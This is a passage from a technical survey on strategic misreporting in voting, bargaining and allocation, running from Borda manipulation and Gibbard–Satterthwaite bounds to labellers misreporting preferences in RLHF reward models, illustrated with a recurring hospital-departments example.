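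Under the scaled sum, a department's best lie does not depend on the other department's report. A department that values y at more than 0.5 prefers it to the coin toss and does best to claim that y is worth 1. One that values y at less than 0.5 does best to claim 0. If both lie in this way and the coin toss also settles ties that include y, y wins only if both prefer it to the coin toss. These lies therefore lead to the same outcomes as honest answers under the consent rule.

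In the example, the pharmacy would claim 0 and restore the coin toss. If both departments valued y at 0.6, both would claim 1 and get y, whereas under the Nash rule they could lose the compromise if both lied. But lies can still block a worthwhile compromise. If the ward values y at 0.9 and the pharmacy values it at 0.3, y is worth 1.2 to them in total, but they end up with the coin toss.

If the departments could pay money, the hospital could remove the incentive to lie with a *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, which picks the option with the highest total value and charges each party for its effect on the others. Suppose x, y and z have monetary values of 100, 60 and 0 to the ward, and 0, 60 and 90 to the pharmacy. The mechanism picks y, with a total of 120. Without the ward, the pharmacy would have had z and gained 90 instead of 60, so the ward pays 30. Likewise, the pharmacy pays 40.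 The ward's value minus its payment always equals the total value of the chosen option minus 90, and the ward cannot affect the 90. It therefore wants the option with the highest true total, which it secures by reporting honestly. This works only if each party's utility is its value for the option minus its payment, and an outsider has to keep the combined payment of 70. In a sale of a single object, the outsider has to pay instead, because the buyer pays the seller's cost while the seller receives the buyer's value. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this subsidy averages 1/6, the figure from Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting. Payments may also be unacceptable. Börgers and Postl exclude them because spouses rarely pay each other to settle a disagreement and voters do not attach payments to their ballots.

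### Paying with probability

Without money, a department can still give up some of its chance of getting its favourite in exchange for a better chance of y. Börgers and Postl asked whether such trades could make an efficient rule truthful. In their model, the two rankings are known and opposed, and the values for y are private and independent of each other.

Suppose the ward values y at t, the pharmacy values y at r, and the rule picks y whenever t + r is more than 1. Otherwise, the ward gets x with probability 1 − r, and the pharmacy gets z with probability 1 − t. The ward then compares y, worth t, with a chance of x worth 1 − r. It prefers y exactly when t + r is more than 1, so it has no reason to lie. The same is true of the pharmacy.

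But the rule is impossible to carry out, because the probabilities it requires can add up to more than 1. If both departments value y at 0.3, it has to pick x and z with probability 0.7 each. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probabilities of x, y and z add up to 7/6 on average. Börgers and Postl prove that any efficient rule under which honesty is an equilibrium would need the same average probabilities, so no such rule exists.

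Giving one department more weight does not help. If the hospital gives the ward more weight, the efficient rule picks only x or y. The pharmacy then has no chance of getting its favourite, z, so it gains by exaggerating its value for y and gives up nothing.

With equal weights, the best rule that keeps both departments honest is nevertheless nearly efficient. Börgers and Postl computed it for 80 evenly spaced values per department. It picks y when the two values add up to more than 1, except when one of them is below about 0.08. Total utility is about 0.015% lower than under the efficient rule. In calculations with 100 different distributions of values, the loss was always below 0.025%. With unequal weights it was larger, reaching about 5%.

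They also give a simpler rule that is nearly as good. It picks y if the two reported values add up to at least 1 and neither is below 0.087. On average over the other department's possible values, a department that reports a value s between 0.087 and 0.913 gets y with probability s and its favourite with probability 0.416 − s²/2. The table shows the results for a department whose true value is 0.6.

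| Report | Chance of y | Chance of favourite | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.291 | 0.591 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.60 | 0.236 | 0.596 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.171 | 0.591 |

The incentive to be honest comes from rare cases. If the pharmacy's value is below 0.087, the rule never picks y, and the ward's chance of x is 0.97 if it reports 0.5 but only 0.06 if it reports 0.9. In most other cases without a compromise, the rule tosses a coin, as the scaled sum does. So a ward that knew the pharmacy's value was 0.3 could still raise its utility from 0.5 to 0.6 by claiming 0.71. The rule keeps the ward honest only because the ward does not know the pharmacy's value and the designer has correctly judged how likely each value is.

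The next table compares the rules for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A coin toss gives the departments an average total of 1, and efficient choices would raise it to 7/6. The last column shows how much of that extra 1/6 each rule achieves.

| Rule | When it picks y | Honesty | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient choice | Values add up to more than 1 | Not an equilibrium | 100% |
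| Börgers and Postl's best rule | Nearly the same cases | Best on average | 99.9% |
| Best rule if each department can insist on a coin toss | Values add up to at least 1.25 | Best on average | 84% |
| Consent rule | Both values are above 0.5 | Strategyproof | 75% |
| Random dictatorship | Never | Strategyproof | 0% |

The 84% and 75% match the figures for sealed prices and a fixed price in the sale of a single object, because the calculations have the same form. In this setting, the right to refuse causes a far greater loss than the lack of money. A hospital that can impose a rule on its departments loses almost nothing by choosing a truthful one, provided it knows their rankings and how their values are distributed.

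### When every ranking is equally likely

Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, considers voters whose rankings are also private. He assumes that every ranking is equally likely, that voters' preferences are independent, and that all voters' utilities come from the same distribution.

Under these assumptions, no voter can expect to gain by casting a false Borda ballot. The false ballots described earlier worked because the voter knew which options were strong. A voter who thinks all options are equally likely to do well can expect only to hurt an option they like by ranking it lower.

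Kim proves that with five or more voters, some cardinal rule is Bayesian incentive compatible and gives higher average total utility than any ordinal rule. The same is true for two voters if, on average, the value they place on their middle option is no more than halfway between the values they place on the options above and below it.

His example has two voters and three options, and each voter's value for the middle option is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Voters give 1 point to their favourite, 0 to their last choice, and either 0.354 or 0.854 to the middle option. The option with the most points wins, and ties are broken at random with equal chances. Giving the middle option the higher score makes it more likely to win but makes the favourite less likely to win, so voters do best to give the higher score if they value the middle option at more than 0.707. A voter who values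 it at 0.707 is indifferent between the two scores. The scores are the average values for the middle option among voters below and above this cutoff.

Kim's rule gives an average total utility of 1.625 (117/72), compared with 1.583 (114/72) for the Borda count, the best ordinal rule in this example. Kim's rule does not conflict with the result of Ehlers and colleagues, because its outcome can jump when a voter's value crosses the cutoff.

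Kim's rule does not beat the Borda count in every case. If the ward and the pharmacy each value y at 0.6, each gives it 0.354 points. Its total of 0.707 is less than the 1 point each for x and z, so a coin toss decides between x and z, which is worth 0.50 to each department. Under the Borda count, all three options would tie, and an equal lottery over them is worth 0.53 to each department. Kim's rule does better in other cases, such as when one department values y at 0.8 and the other at 0.6, and y wins outright.

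The assumption that every ranking is equally likely is also fragile. Suppose voters know that almost everyone ranks option a last and that these voters are split between b and c. Under the Borda count, a voter who likes a best and b almost as much gains by ranking b first, because this makes c less likely to win. As Kim recounts, Majumdar and Sen studied rules that use only rankings, satisfy unanimity and do not use chance. They showed in 2004 that, for almost all beliefs under which voters' rankings are independent, honesty is an equilibrium under such a rule only if the rule is dictatorial.

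## How hard misreports are to find and how much they cost, 1989–2024

A voter who could gain from a false ballot still has to work out which ballot to cast, and this difficulty might protect against misreporting. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) showed that under one voting rule the calculation can take impractically long, even for a voter who knows all the other ballots.

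### Rules that make a winning lie hard to compute

Suppose a voter knows every other ballot and wants option A to win. With 20 options there are more than two quintillion possible rankings, so the voter cannot try them all. For many rules, Bartholdi and colleagues give a shortcut:

- Put A first.
- Fill the next place with any option that can go there without stopping A from winning.
- Repeat until the ballot is full. If at some point no option fits, no ballot elects A.

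In the earlier Borda example, voter 1's true ranking was ABCD and the other ballots were BACD and CBAD. Those two ballots give A 3 points, B 5, C 4 and D 0. Voter 1 puts A first, which brings A to 6. Second place is worth 2 points, which would put B ahead of A and tie C with A, so voter 1 puts D second. C can take third place without catching A, which leaves B last. The resulting ballot is ADCB, the same misreport that elected A. With 20 options, the shortcut needs at most 400 checks. It also works for plurality and for Copeland's method, which scores each option by the number of majority contests it wins minus the number it loses.

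The shortcut fails for *second-order Copeland*, which breaks ties by adding up the Copeland scores of the options each tied option has beaten. Chess federations have used this tie-break or close variants of it. Under this rule, a ballot that helps one option also helps every option that has beaten it, so a voter who raises a harmless option may strengthen a rival.

Bartholdi and colleagues constructed elections in which this makes the search very hard. The voter's favourite, c, ties with several rivals on the main score. There are also n pairs of minor options with tied contests, each of which the voter's ballot will decide. Every rival has beaten three of the minor options, and catches up with c if all three win their remaining contests. The voter must therefore make at least one of each rival's three options lose. There are 2ⁿ ways to settle the contests, and finding one that works is equivalent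 to a standard problem in logic. The problem is *NP-complete*, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also provide fast methods for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of them.

This protects only elections with many options. The ward can rank the assistant's three settings in only six ways, so it could try them all. NP-completeness also concerns the hardest cases and doesn't show how common they are. Bartholdi and colleagues accept this, and add that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has the same weakness.

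*AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) names only two other natural rules that were known to be hard for a single voter to manipulate, the single transferable vote and ranked pairs. Under some other rules, the problem becomes NP-complete when two voters coordinate their lies. Even so, researchers found a quick method for the Borda count that may miss a group's winning plan but, if one exists, always succeeds when the group gains one more member.

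### How often a random lie succeeds

Mathematicians have also tried to show that opportunities to gain by lying cannot be too rare. They assume that each voter's ranking is random, with all rankings equally likely, and measure how far a rule is from the exceptions to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Roughly, this distance ε is the share of ballot combinations for which the winner would have to change to make the rule dictatorial or leave it with only two possible winners.

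The three-option result mentioned earlier is from *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011). It shows that a random false ballot by a random voter succeeds with probability at least a constant times ε⁶/n, where n is the number of voters. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) covered four or more options, but only for *neutral* rules, which treat all options alike. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removed that restriction. The table gives the minimum share of ballot combinations in which some voter can gain by lying, for m options.

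| Result | Rules covered | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | Any rule, three options | constant × ε⁶ / n |
| Isaksson and colleagues | Neutral rules, four or more options | ε² / (10⁴ n³ m³⁰) |
| Mossel and Rácz | Any rule, three or more options | ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶) |

Isaksson and colleagues show that choosing a random voter and shuffling four neighbouring options on that voter's ballot produces a successful misreport with probability at least ε²/(10⁹ n⁴ m³⁴). A computer that can work out the winner can therefore search for one by trial and error.

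These probabilities are "not negligible" only in the technical sense that they shrink no faster than a fixed power of n and m as voters or options are added, so the decline is not exponential. The bounds are useless for a small committee. With ten voters and four options, the bound for neutral rules is below 1 in 10²⁵. There are only about 6 × 10¹³ possible combinations of ballots, so the one manipulable combination that the original theorem guarantees is already a larger share than that. Mossel and Rácz say that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them.

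Under plurality, a single voter can change the result only when the leading options are almost tied. Friedgut and colleagues note that the share of ballot combinations in which this happens falls at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. According to Faliszewski and Procaccia, under points-based rules a group much smaller than √n can almost never gain by misreporting, while a much larger group almost always can. With 10,000 voters, the threshold is a group of around 100.

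The bounds depend heavily on assuming that ballots are random, whereas real preferences tend to follow patterns. Friedgut and colleagues also point out that a few voters might have most of the opportunities to gain by misreporting, while others have none. So the bounds rule out a perfect computational defence, at least for random ballots, but a rule could still be hard for most real voters to exploit.

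### Neural networks as manipulators

Real voters rarely know all the other ballots, but under an ordinary rule this uncertainty is not enough by itself to make honesty the best strategy. Kim's result from the previous section, that uncertainty can remove the incentive to lie, relies on voters believing that every ranking is equally likely. Leung, Lui and Pass (2018), in *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*, require honesty to be best on average for voters who believe that the others' rankings are independent draws from a common distribution, whatever that distribution is. They show that if such a rule also treats voters alike and almost always elects an option when everyone ranks it first, it must be almost the same as random dictatorship.

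Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to study how much a partly informed voter can gain by misreporting. Each network acted as one voter in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates, in which all the other voters were honest. It received its own utilities and one of six kinds of information, such as the number of first places for each candidate, the winner under honest ballots, or the *majority matrix*, which shows who would win each two-way contest.

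The researchers trained each network to pick a ranking that would have been optimal for a voter who knew every ballot. They then tested it on new elections and measured the voter's average gain in utility, as a share of the difference in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates. They compared this with the gain of an ideal manipulator with full information. They used 26 network sizes because a rule that only large networks can exploit is presumably harder to exploit.

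| Voting method | How it picks a winner | How the networks did |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Most points | Large gains, even for small networks with only the majority matrix |
| Plurality | Most first places | Large gains; the order of candidates by first places was enough |
| Black's | A candidate who beats every other by majority, or else the Borda winner | Shared some of Borda's weakness |
| Instant runoff | Repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places | Small gains, though an ideal manipulator did well |
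| Nanson | Repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores | Some gains in two of three models of voters |
| Stable Voting | Narrows down the Split Cycle winners to avoid ties | Barely any gain with 11 voters, more with 10 |
| Minimax | The candidate whose worst majority defeat is smallest | Among the smallest gains |
| Split Cycle | Ignores the narrowest majority in each cycle and picks whoever is then undefeated | Among the smallest gains |

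Among the three models of voters, the gains from misreporting were largest when each voter's utilities were independent and random. They were smallest when voters and candidates had positions on a two-dimensional map and voters preferred nearby candidates. In the map model, even the best networks could not gain by misreporting under Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle.

Borda was probably easier to exploit than instant runoff because a Borda voter can usually gain by ranking a strong rival last, and the majority matrix shows which rivals are strong. Under instant runoff, a lie works only if it changes the order in which candidates are eliminated. Suppose the voter's true ranking is ABC, there are 17 other voters, and a tie for last place eliminates the candidate later in the alphabet.

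| Other ballots | Result if the voter reports ABC | Result if the voter reports CAB |
|---|---|---|
| 7 ABC, 5 BAC, 5 CBA | C goes out, then B beats A | B goes out, then A beats C |
| 7 ABC, 7 BAC, 3 CBA | C goes out, then B beats A | C goes out, then B beats A |

The lie works only in the first row. In both rows, honest majorities prefer B to A, B to C and A to C, so a manipulator who sees only the majority matrix cannot tell the rows apart, but an ideal manipulator can because it knows the exact ballots. Other information helped the networks more. When they knew who would win under honest ballots, they achieved 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's gain against instant runoff, but almost none of it against Minimax or Split Cycle.

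Worst-case hardness may matter little in a small election. Under Nanson's method, finding a successful misreport is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, yet Holliday and colleagues' neural networks learned to gain from misreporting with six candidates or fewer. The networks achieved a smaller share of the ideal gain as the number of candidates rose from three to six. The researchers could not test more than six because the networks had to choose among every possible ranking.

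Their experiments also do not show what happens when many voters lie. An example from Faliszewski and Procaccia shows how bad the result can be under the Borda count. Of 209 voters, 104 rank the options LBU, 98 rank them BLU and 7 rank them UBL. Supporters of L and B each try to hurt the other side by ranking its favourite last.

| | L | B | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 306 | 307 | 14 |
| One supporter of L reports LUB | 306 | 306 | 15 |
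| All supporters of L and B put the other last | 208 | 203 | 216 |

One liar produces a tie between the two popular options, but if all 202 supporters of L and B lie, they elect the option they all like least. Lying can therefore do great harm when everyone follows the same advice to lie, even under a rule that gives a single liar only a small gain.

### The worst equilibrium in bargaining

Research on bargaining has measured this collective harm by the *price of anarchy*, the ratio between welfare under honest reports and welfare in the worst equilibrium of the misreporting game. A value of 1 means that misreporting does no harm. In *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016) calculated this ratio for rules that aim to maximise the Nash product. They measured welfare by the geometric mean of the parties' utilities, which for two parties is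 the square root of the Nash product.

Suppose the ward and the pharmacy must divide 100 nursing hours and 100 pharmacist hours, and get nothing if they disagree. The 100 nursing hours are worth 0.8 to the ward and the 100 pharmacist hours 0.2, and smaller amounts are worth proportionally less. The pharmacy's values are the reverse. With honest reports, the Nash rule gives the ward all the nursing hours and the pharmacy all the pharmacist hours, so each gets a value of 0.80.

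The ward can gain by claiming to have almost the same tastes as the pharmacy. Nursing hours then appear to be worth little to either department, so the rule also gives the ward about 37 pharmacist hours as compensation. The ward's true utility rises to about 0.87 and the pharmacy's falls to 0.50. The pharmacy cannot recover by lying, because the Nash rule guarantees the ward at least half of its highest reported utility, so these reports are nearly an equilibrium. The geometric mean of the two true utilities falls from 0.80 to 0.66, a ratio of 1.21. Sobel's market-like equilibrium would keep both departments at 0.80, but the price of anarchy is based only on the worst equilibrium.

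This rule is known as the *Fisher market mechanism* because it gives the same result as a market in which the parties have equal budgets of token money and their reports determine the prices. When parties value goods in proportion to the amount they receive, as here, Brânzei and colleagues show that its price of anarchy is between e^(1/e), about 1.445, and 2. In the worst case, misreporting therefore reduces the geometric mean to somewhere between 50% and 69% of its level under honest reporting. Even then, with n parties and equal budgets, each party gets at least 1/n of the value it would get from having all the goods. In the example, the pharmacy gets exactly this minimum.

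The mechanism does much worse when parties need goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Its price of anarchy then grows in proportion to the number of parties. In an extreme case, four departments share four machines, and each department can use only one machine, different from the others'. If they all claim to need equal time on every machine, the Nash rule gives each department a quarter of each machine. No department can get more than a quarter of the machine it needs by changing only its own report, because the other three still claim equal time on every machine. Each department could have had the whole of the machine it needs, so they lose three-quarters of their utility by misreporting.

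Brânzei and colleagues found that an older procedure, *Trading Post*, does better. Each party divides its token budget among the goods instead of reporting utilities, and receives a share of each good proportional to what it spent on it. With the four machines, a department can put its whole budget on the one it needs, and the others have no reason to bid against it. When all parties need goods in fixed proportions, the designer can bring the price of anarchy as close to 1 as desired. For all concave utilities, the price of anarchy is at most 2.

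Under Trading Post, a party that changes its bids does not change what the other parties spend. It can affect the prices only of goods it spends money on, so it has to spend money to feign interest in a good. Under the Fisher mechanism, one false report can change every price and every other party's share.

In the Trading Post equilibrium for the staff hours, each department spends 80% of its tokens on the hours it values more. The ward receives 80 nursing hours and 20 pharmacist hours, which are worth 0.68 to it, and the pharmacy also gets 0.68. Both lose some value because each has an incentive to bid a little for the hours the other prefers.

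### Honesty by withholding part of each share

Richard Cole, Vasilis Gkatzelis and Gagan Goel designed a strategyproof alternative in 2013, the *Partial Allocation mechanism*. It works out the Nash division from the reports, but lets each party keep only part of its share. The fraction that party i keeps is

(product of the other parties' utilities when i takes part) / (product of their utilities if i were absent).

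A party loses more of its share the more its presence reduces what the others get. In the example, the pharmacy gets 0.8 when the ward takes part and would get 1 without it. The ward therefore keeps 80% of its nursing hours, and the hours it keeps are worth 0.64 to it. The same calculation applies to the pharmacy.

If any fraction of a bundle is worth that fraction of the whole, a party's final utility is its utility from the Nash division times the fraction it keeps. This equals the product of all the parties' utilities, divided by a number that the party cannot affect. Each party therefore wants the rule to maximise the true product, and honest reporting ensures this. The mechanism works like a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, but withholds goods instead of charging payments.

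| Procedure for the staff hours | Ward | Pharmacy | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash rule, both honest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Trading Post, in equilibrium | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Nash rule, ward imitates the pharmacy | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Partial Allocation | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Equal split of all hours | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Here honest reporting reduces welfare slightly more than the misreport does, but both departments share the loss equally and neither needs to guess what the other will report.

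According to Brânzei and colleagues, Partial Allocation guarantees every party at least 1/e, or about 37%, of what it would receive in the honest market outcome. When n parties compete for a single good, for example, each keeps a fraction ((n − 1)/n)^(n−1) of its equal share, which is 1/2 for two parties, 4/9 for three, and approaches 1/e as n grows. Discarding the rest achieves nothing in this case, because an equal split would also give no party a reason to misreport. The mechanism is useful when parties want different things, because each then takes little from the others and keeps most of its share.

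Nobody may use the withheld goods, because if the hospital gave the ward's 20 idle nursing hours to the pharmacy, the pharmacy could gain by misreporting to make the ward lose more. Brânzei and colleagues consider this waste unacceptable in many real situations. The mechanism also does not suit choosing among the assistant's settings x, y and z, because the hospital cannot withhold part of a shared setting from only one department.

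### Lies that need no calculation

Some lies are tempting even to a party who knows nothing about the others' reports. Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill call a lie an *obvious manipulation* if either its best or its worst possible result is better than the corresponding result of honesty. A party can check this by considering only the best and worst cases.

In *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, Psomas and Verma (2022) applied the definition of an obvious manipulation to indivisible items. They proved that, for any number of parties, every mechanism that maximises the Nash product of the parties' utilities has an obvious manipulation.

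Suppose the ward and the pharmacy must share a scanner and a printer, and the ward values the scanner at 0.9 and the printer at 0.1. If the ward is honest and the pharmacy wants only the scanner, the product is positive only if the ward gets the printer, so the ward's worst result is 0.1. If the ward instead claims that the printer is worthless to it, and the pharmacy has any use for the printer, the product is positive only if the ward gets the scanner. If both departments claim to want only the scanner, the product is zero however the items are divided, and a tie-break decides. The tie-break must favor one of the departments, and if it favors the ward, the lie guarantees the ward 0.9.

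Maximising the sum of utilities need not create such a temptation. Psomas and Verma scale each party's reports so that its values for all the items add up to 1. With two parties, an obvious manipulation still exists, such as the ward's lie about the printer. With three or more, they found a mechanism that has none. For every item, at least one of the other parties can then report a higher value than any given party does, so with a suitable tie-break a party may end up with nothing whether it lies or not. If the parties take turns picking items instead, there is also no obvious manipulation, and no party envies another's bundle once it disregards one item in that bundle.

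A voting rule with no obvious manipulation is only weakly protected against misreporting. Psomas and Verma cite a result that the Borda count has no obvious manipulation, although it was one of the easiest methods for neural networks to exploit. With enough other voters, a voter's best and worst possible outcomes are the same whether they lie or not, because the other ballots can elect their favourite or their last choice whatever they report. A voter with even a little information about the likely result can ignore those extremes and rank their favourite's strongest rival last.

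### Why the two kinds of measurement do not share a scale

Holliday and colleagues measured how much one liar gains on average while everyone else is honest. The price of anarchy measures how much all the parties lose, in the worst case, when each responds to the others' lies. Liars can gain without making the group worse off. In the Florida example, Nader's supporters gained by voting for Gore, and most voters preferred the result.

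In the earlier bargain over the assistant's settings, a department that lied alone gained 0.06. In the equilibrium where both departments chose at random whether to lie, each got 0.52 instead of 0.60, a ratio of 1.15. Neither the gain nor the ratio can be calculated from the other without knowing the rest of the game.

A ratio of utilities also needs a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to every utility leaves the difference between 0.60 and 0.52 unchanged but lowers their ratio from 1.15 to 1.05. In bargaining, the disagreement point provides a meaningful zero. A vote has no such point, so a price of anarchy for the Borda count would depend on where the analyst set zero.

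## AI systems trained on the reports of interested people, 2023–2026

Developers who train AI systems on human judgements must combine the preferences of people who disagree, often without deliberately choosing a voting or bargaining rule. Their standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People called labellers compare two answers to the same query and mark the one they prefer. The developer fits a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, called a reward, to predict which answers labellers will prefer, and then trains the system to give answers with high rewards.

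Most reward models treat labellers as somewhat unpredictable. Under the usual formula, a labeller who values one answer at r and another at s chooses the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(s − r)). They choose the answer they value more 73% of the time if the values differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. A labeller who chooses more consistently therefore appears to have a stronger preference, which makes labels an unusual kind of cardinal report.

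A labeller who cares how the system behaves can misreport by choosing an answer they like less. They can also exaggerate by choosing their preferred answer more consistently than their real judgement warrants.

### The Borda count in the reward model

In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that standard RLHF implicitly combines preferences by the Borda count. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this happens even when designers intend to stay neutral about how to weigh people's preferences.

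In the simplest case, labellers compare every pair of answers equally often and the reward model can give each answer any number. The rewards then rank the answers as the Borda count would. Fitting the model makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An answer with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so it also won more comparisons. Each win is a Borda point, since the Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another.

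The false ballot from the earlier Borda example therefore works here too. Suppose three labellers with the same true rankings, ABCD, BACD and CBAD, each compare all six pairs. If they all label honestly, a system that always gives the answer with the highest reward gives B. Labeller 1, who wants A, can instead mark D over B, D over C and C over B, which amounts to the ballot ADCB. The system then gives A, although none of the three false labels involves A.

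The same lie fails if the system chooses in proportion to the labels. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a system that chooses between two answers at a time, with the probabilities that the fitted formula predicts. If the mix of queries is the same in training and in use, people fare as well on average as if the system drew a labeller at random for each query and copied that labeller's choice. With all six pairs equally common, the four answers appear this often:

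| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three honest | 33% | 39% | 28% | 0% |
| Labeller 1 lies | 33% | 28% | 28% | 11% |

The Borda lie leaves A's share unchanged and moves some of the share of labeller 1's second choice to their last choice. So how well the lie works depends on how far the developer trains the system towards its highest-reward answer. RLHF trains the system towards that answer, though developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

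Exaggeration can benefit a labeller even when the system chooses answers in proportion to the labels. Suppose one of ten labellers slightly prefers the first of two answers and would honestly mark it 62% of the time. By always marking it, the labeller raises the system's chance of giving it by almost 4 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that more exaggeration always helps in this setting, so there is no best report. Labellers would have nothing left to exaggerate only if their honest labels were perfectly consistent, in which case pooled training would be strategyproof.

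People are not perfectly consistent. In a kidney-allocation data set that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, respondents changed their answer on 6.9% of repeated comparisons. A labeller who never changes an answer may have strong views, but the labels alone are not enough to tell whether that is the reason.

### False weights

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model labellers who want to steer the trained system. Each of k labellers receives a fixed set of n comparisons. Each answer has features, such as how detailed or cautious it is, and its value to a labeller is the sum of these features, each multiplied by the weight that labeller gives it. A labeller lies by choosing false weights and answering every comparison as a person with those weights would.

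Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing training methods are not strategyproof. One maximises the average value to labellers, and the other, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the value to the worst-off labeller. In an example of the kind they use, answer a scores 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for caution, while answer b scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for caution. Labeller 1 cares only about detail, so their true weights are (1, 0).

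| Aim | Labeller 2's true weights | Result if both are honest | Result if labeller 1 claims (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | (0, 1) | a, worth 0.50 to labeller 1 | b, worth 0.75 to labeller 1 |
| Best for the worst-off | (0.5, 0.5) | a, worth 0.50 to labeller 1 | b, worth 0.75 to labeller 1 |

In both cases, labeller 1 pretends to dislike caution. The bottom row assumes that the system must choose one answer. If it could randomise between the two, under worst-off maximisation the lie would lead it to give b with probability 4/7, and labeller 1 would still gain, with an average of 0.64.

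A single labeller can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten labellers care only about correct doses and an eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain brand, each with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points. The training method accepts weights of up to 10 and maximises the total value.

| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 0.9999 | 0 |
| Brand mention | 0 | 0.01 |
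| Bullet points | 0 | 0.99995 |
| True total value | 9.999 | 0.01 |
| Total if the eleventh labeller claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 10 | 9.999 | 9.9995 |

The lie makes the system choose b, which is almost worthless to everyone. Claiming a weight of 10 for brand mentions would have added only 0.1 to b's total, so the eleventh labeller gains more by lying about a feature that b has plenty of. Capping the weights therefore does not prevent the damage.

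This example follows one that Kleine Buening and colleagues use to prove that one liar can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The example works only because the honest labellers use a small part of the permitted range. If all ten had a weight of 10 for correct doses, answer a would be worth about 100, and one liar could not outweigh them.

### The limit of 1/k

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that no strategyproof training method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible total value, where k is the number of labellers.

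The proof turns an election into a training problem. There is one query with many possible answers, and each answer has a feature unique to it, so labellers can rank the answers in any order. Each labeller values their first choice at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and every other answer at close to 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. That rule must be able to pick at least three different answers, because otherwise labellers who all agree would sometimes get an answer worth almost nothing to them.

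The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that such a method is dictatorial if it does not use chance. The dictator's favourite may be everyone else's last choice, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method then picks an answer with a total value of 1, although another has a total value of almost k.

The proof's section on randomized rules has a gap. It assumes that every strategyproof rule is a mixture of dictatorial rules and rules that choose between two fixed options. Gibbard's 1977 theorem also allows other rules, such as drawing a voter at random and tossing a coin between their top two options. In the proof's test case, each labeller has a different first choice, but all share a second choice, which is the best answer overall. The coin-toss rule picks that answer half the time, so it achieves about half of the highest total, however many labellers there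 are.

The limit still holds if preferences can have any strength, but for a different reason. Suppose each of k labellers cares about a different answer and about nothing else. The rule must give at least one of these answers a probability of 1/k or less. Now suppose that everyone except the labeller who wants that answer cares a million times less than before. Ehlers and colleagues showed that, apart from a negligible set of reports, such changes of scale don't affect the probabilities a strategyproof rule assigns. Almost all the value now lies in that answer, but the rule still picks it at most 1/k of the time.

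Random dictatorship reaches this limit if no labeller assigns a negative value to any answer. Each labeller gets their favourite with probability 1/k, so each expects at least 1/k of the value that any other outcome would give them.

### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the 1/k limit by assuming that the system can adjust each feature independently. They call their method the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a labeller's choices. It has four steps:

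1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately from that person's labels.
2. Work out a range of weights around each estimate that is likely to contain the weights the labeller reported.
3. Consider every way of picking one set of weights from each labeller's range, and for each of these take the median weight for every feature.
4. Choose the behaviour whose value is highest when judged by whichever of these medians is least favourable to it.

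Suppose for now that the developer can observe the reported weights exactly. If the system can set detail and caution anywhere between −1 and 1, in any combination, it should set each feature to 1 if its median weight is positive and to −1 if negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so labellers in effect take a majority vote on each feature. The method is then strategyproof, because a labeller who wants more detail can only hurt themselves by reporting a negative weight for it, and gains nothing by reporting 10 instead of 1.

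The assumption that features can vary independently is strong, and the hospital's three settings violate it. Suppose a safety office joins the ward and the pharmacy. Each setting has two features, whether the assistant answers and whether it sends a copy to a pharmacist. Refusing (z) is worth 0, answering in full (x) is worth the weight on answering, and answering with a copy (y) is worth the sum of both weights. The weights below give the ward and the pharmacy their usual preferences, including a value of 0.6 for y on a scale from 0 to 1.

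| Weight | Ward | Pharmacy | Safety office | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Sending a copy, all honest | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sending a copy, pharmacy lies | −0.4 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

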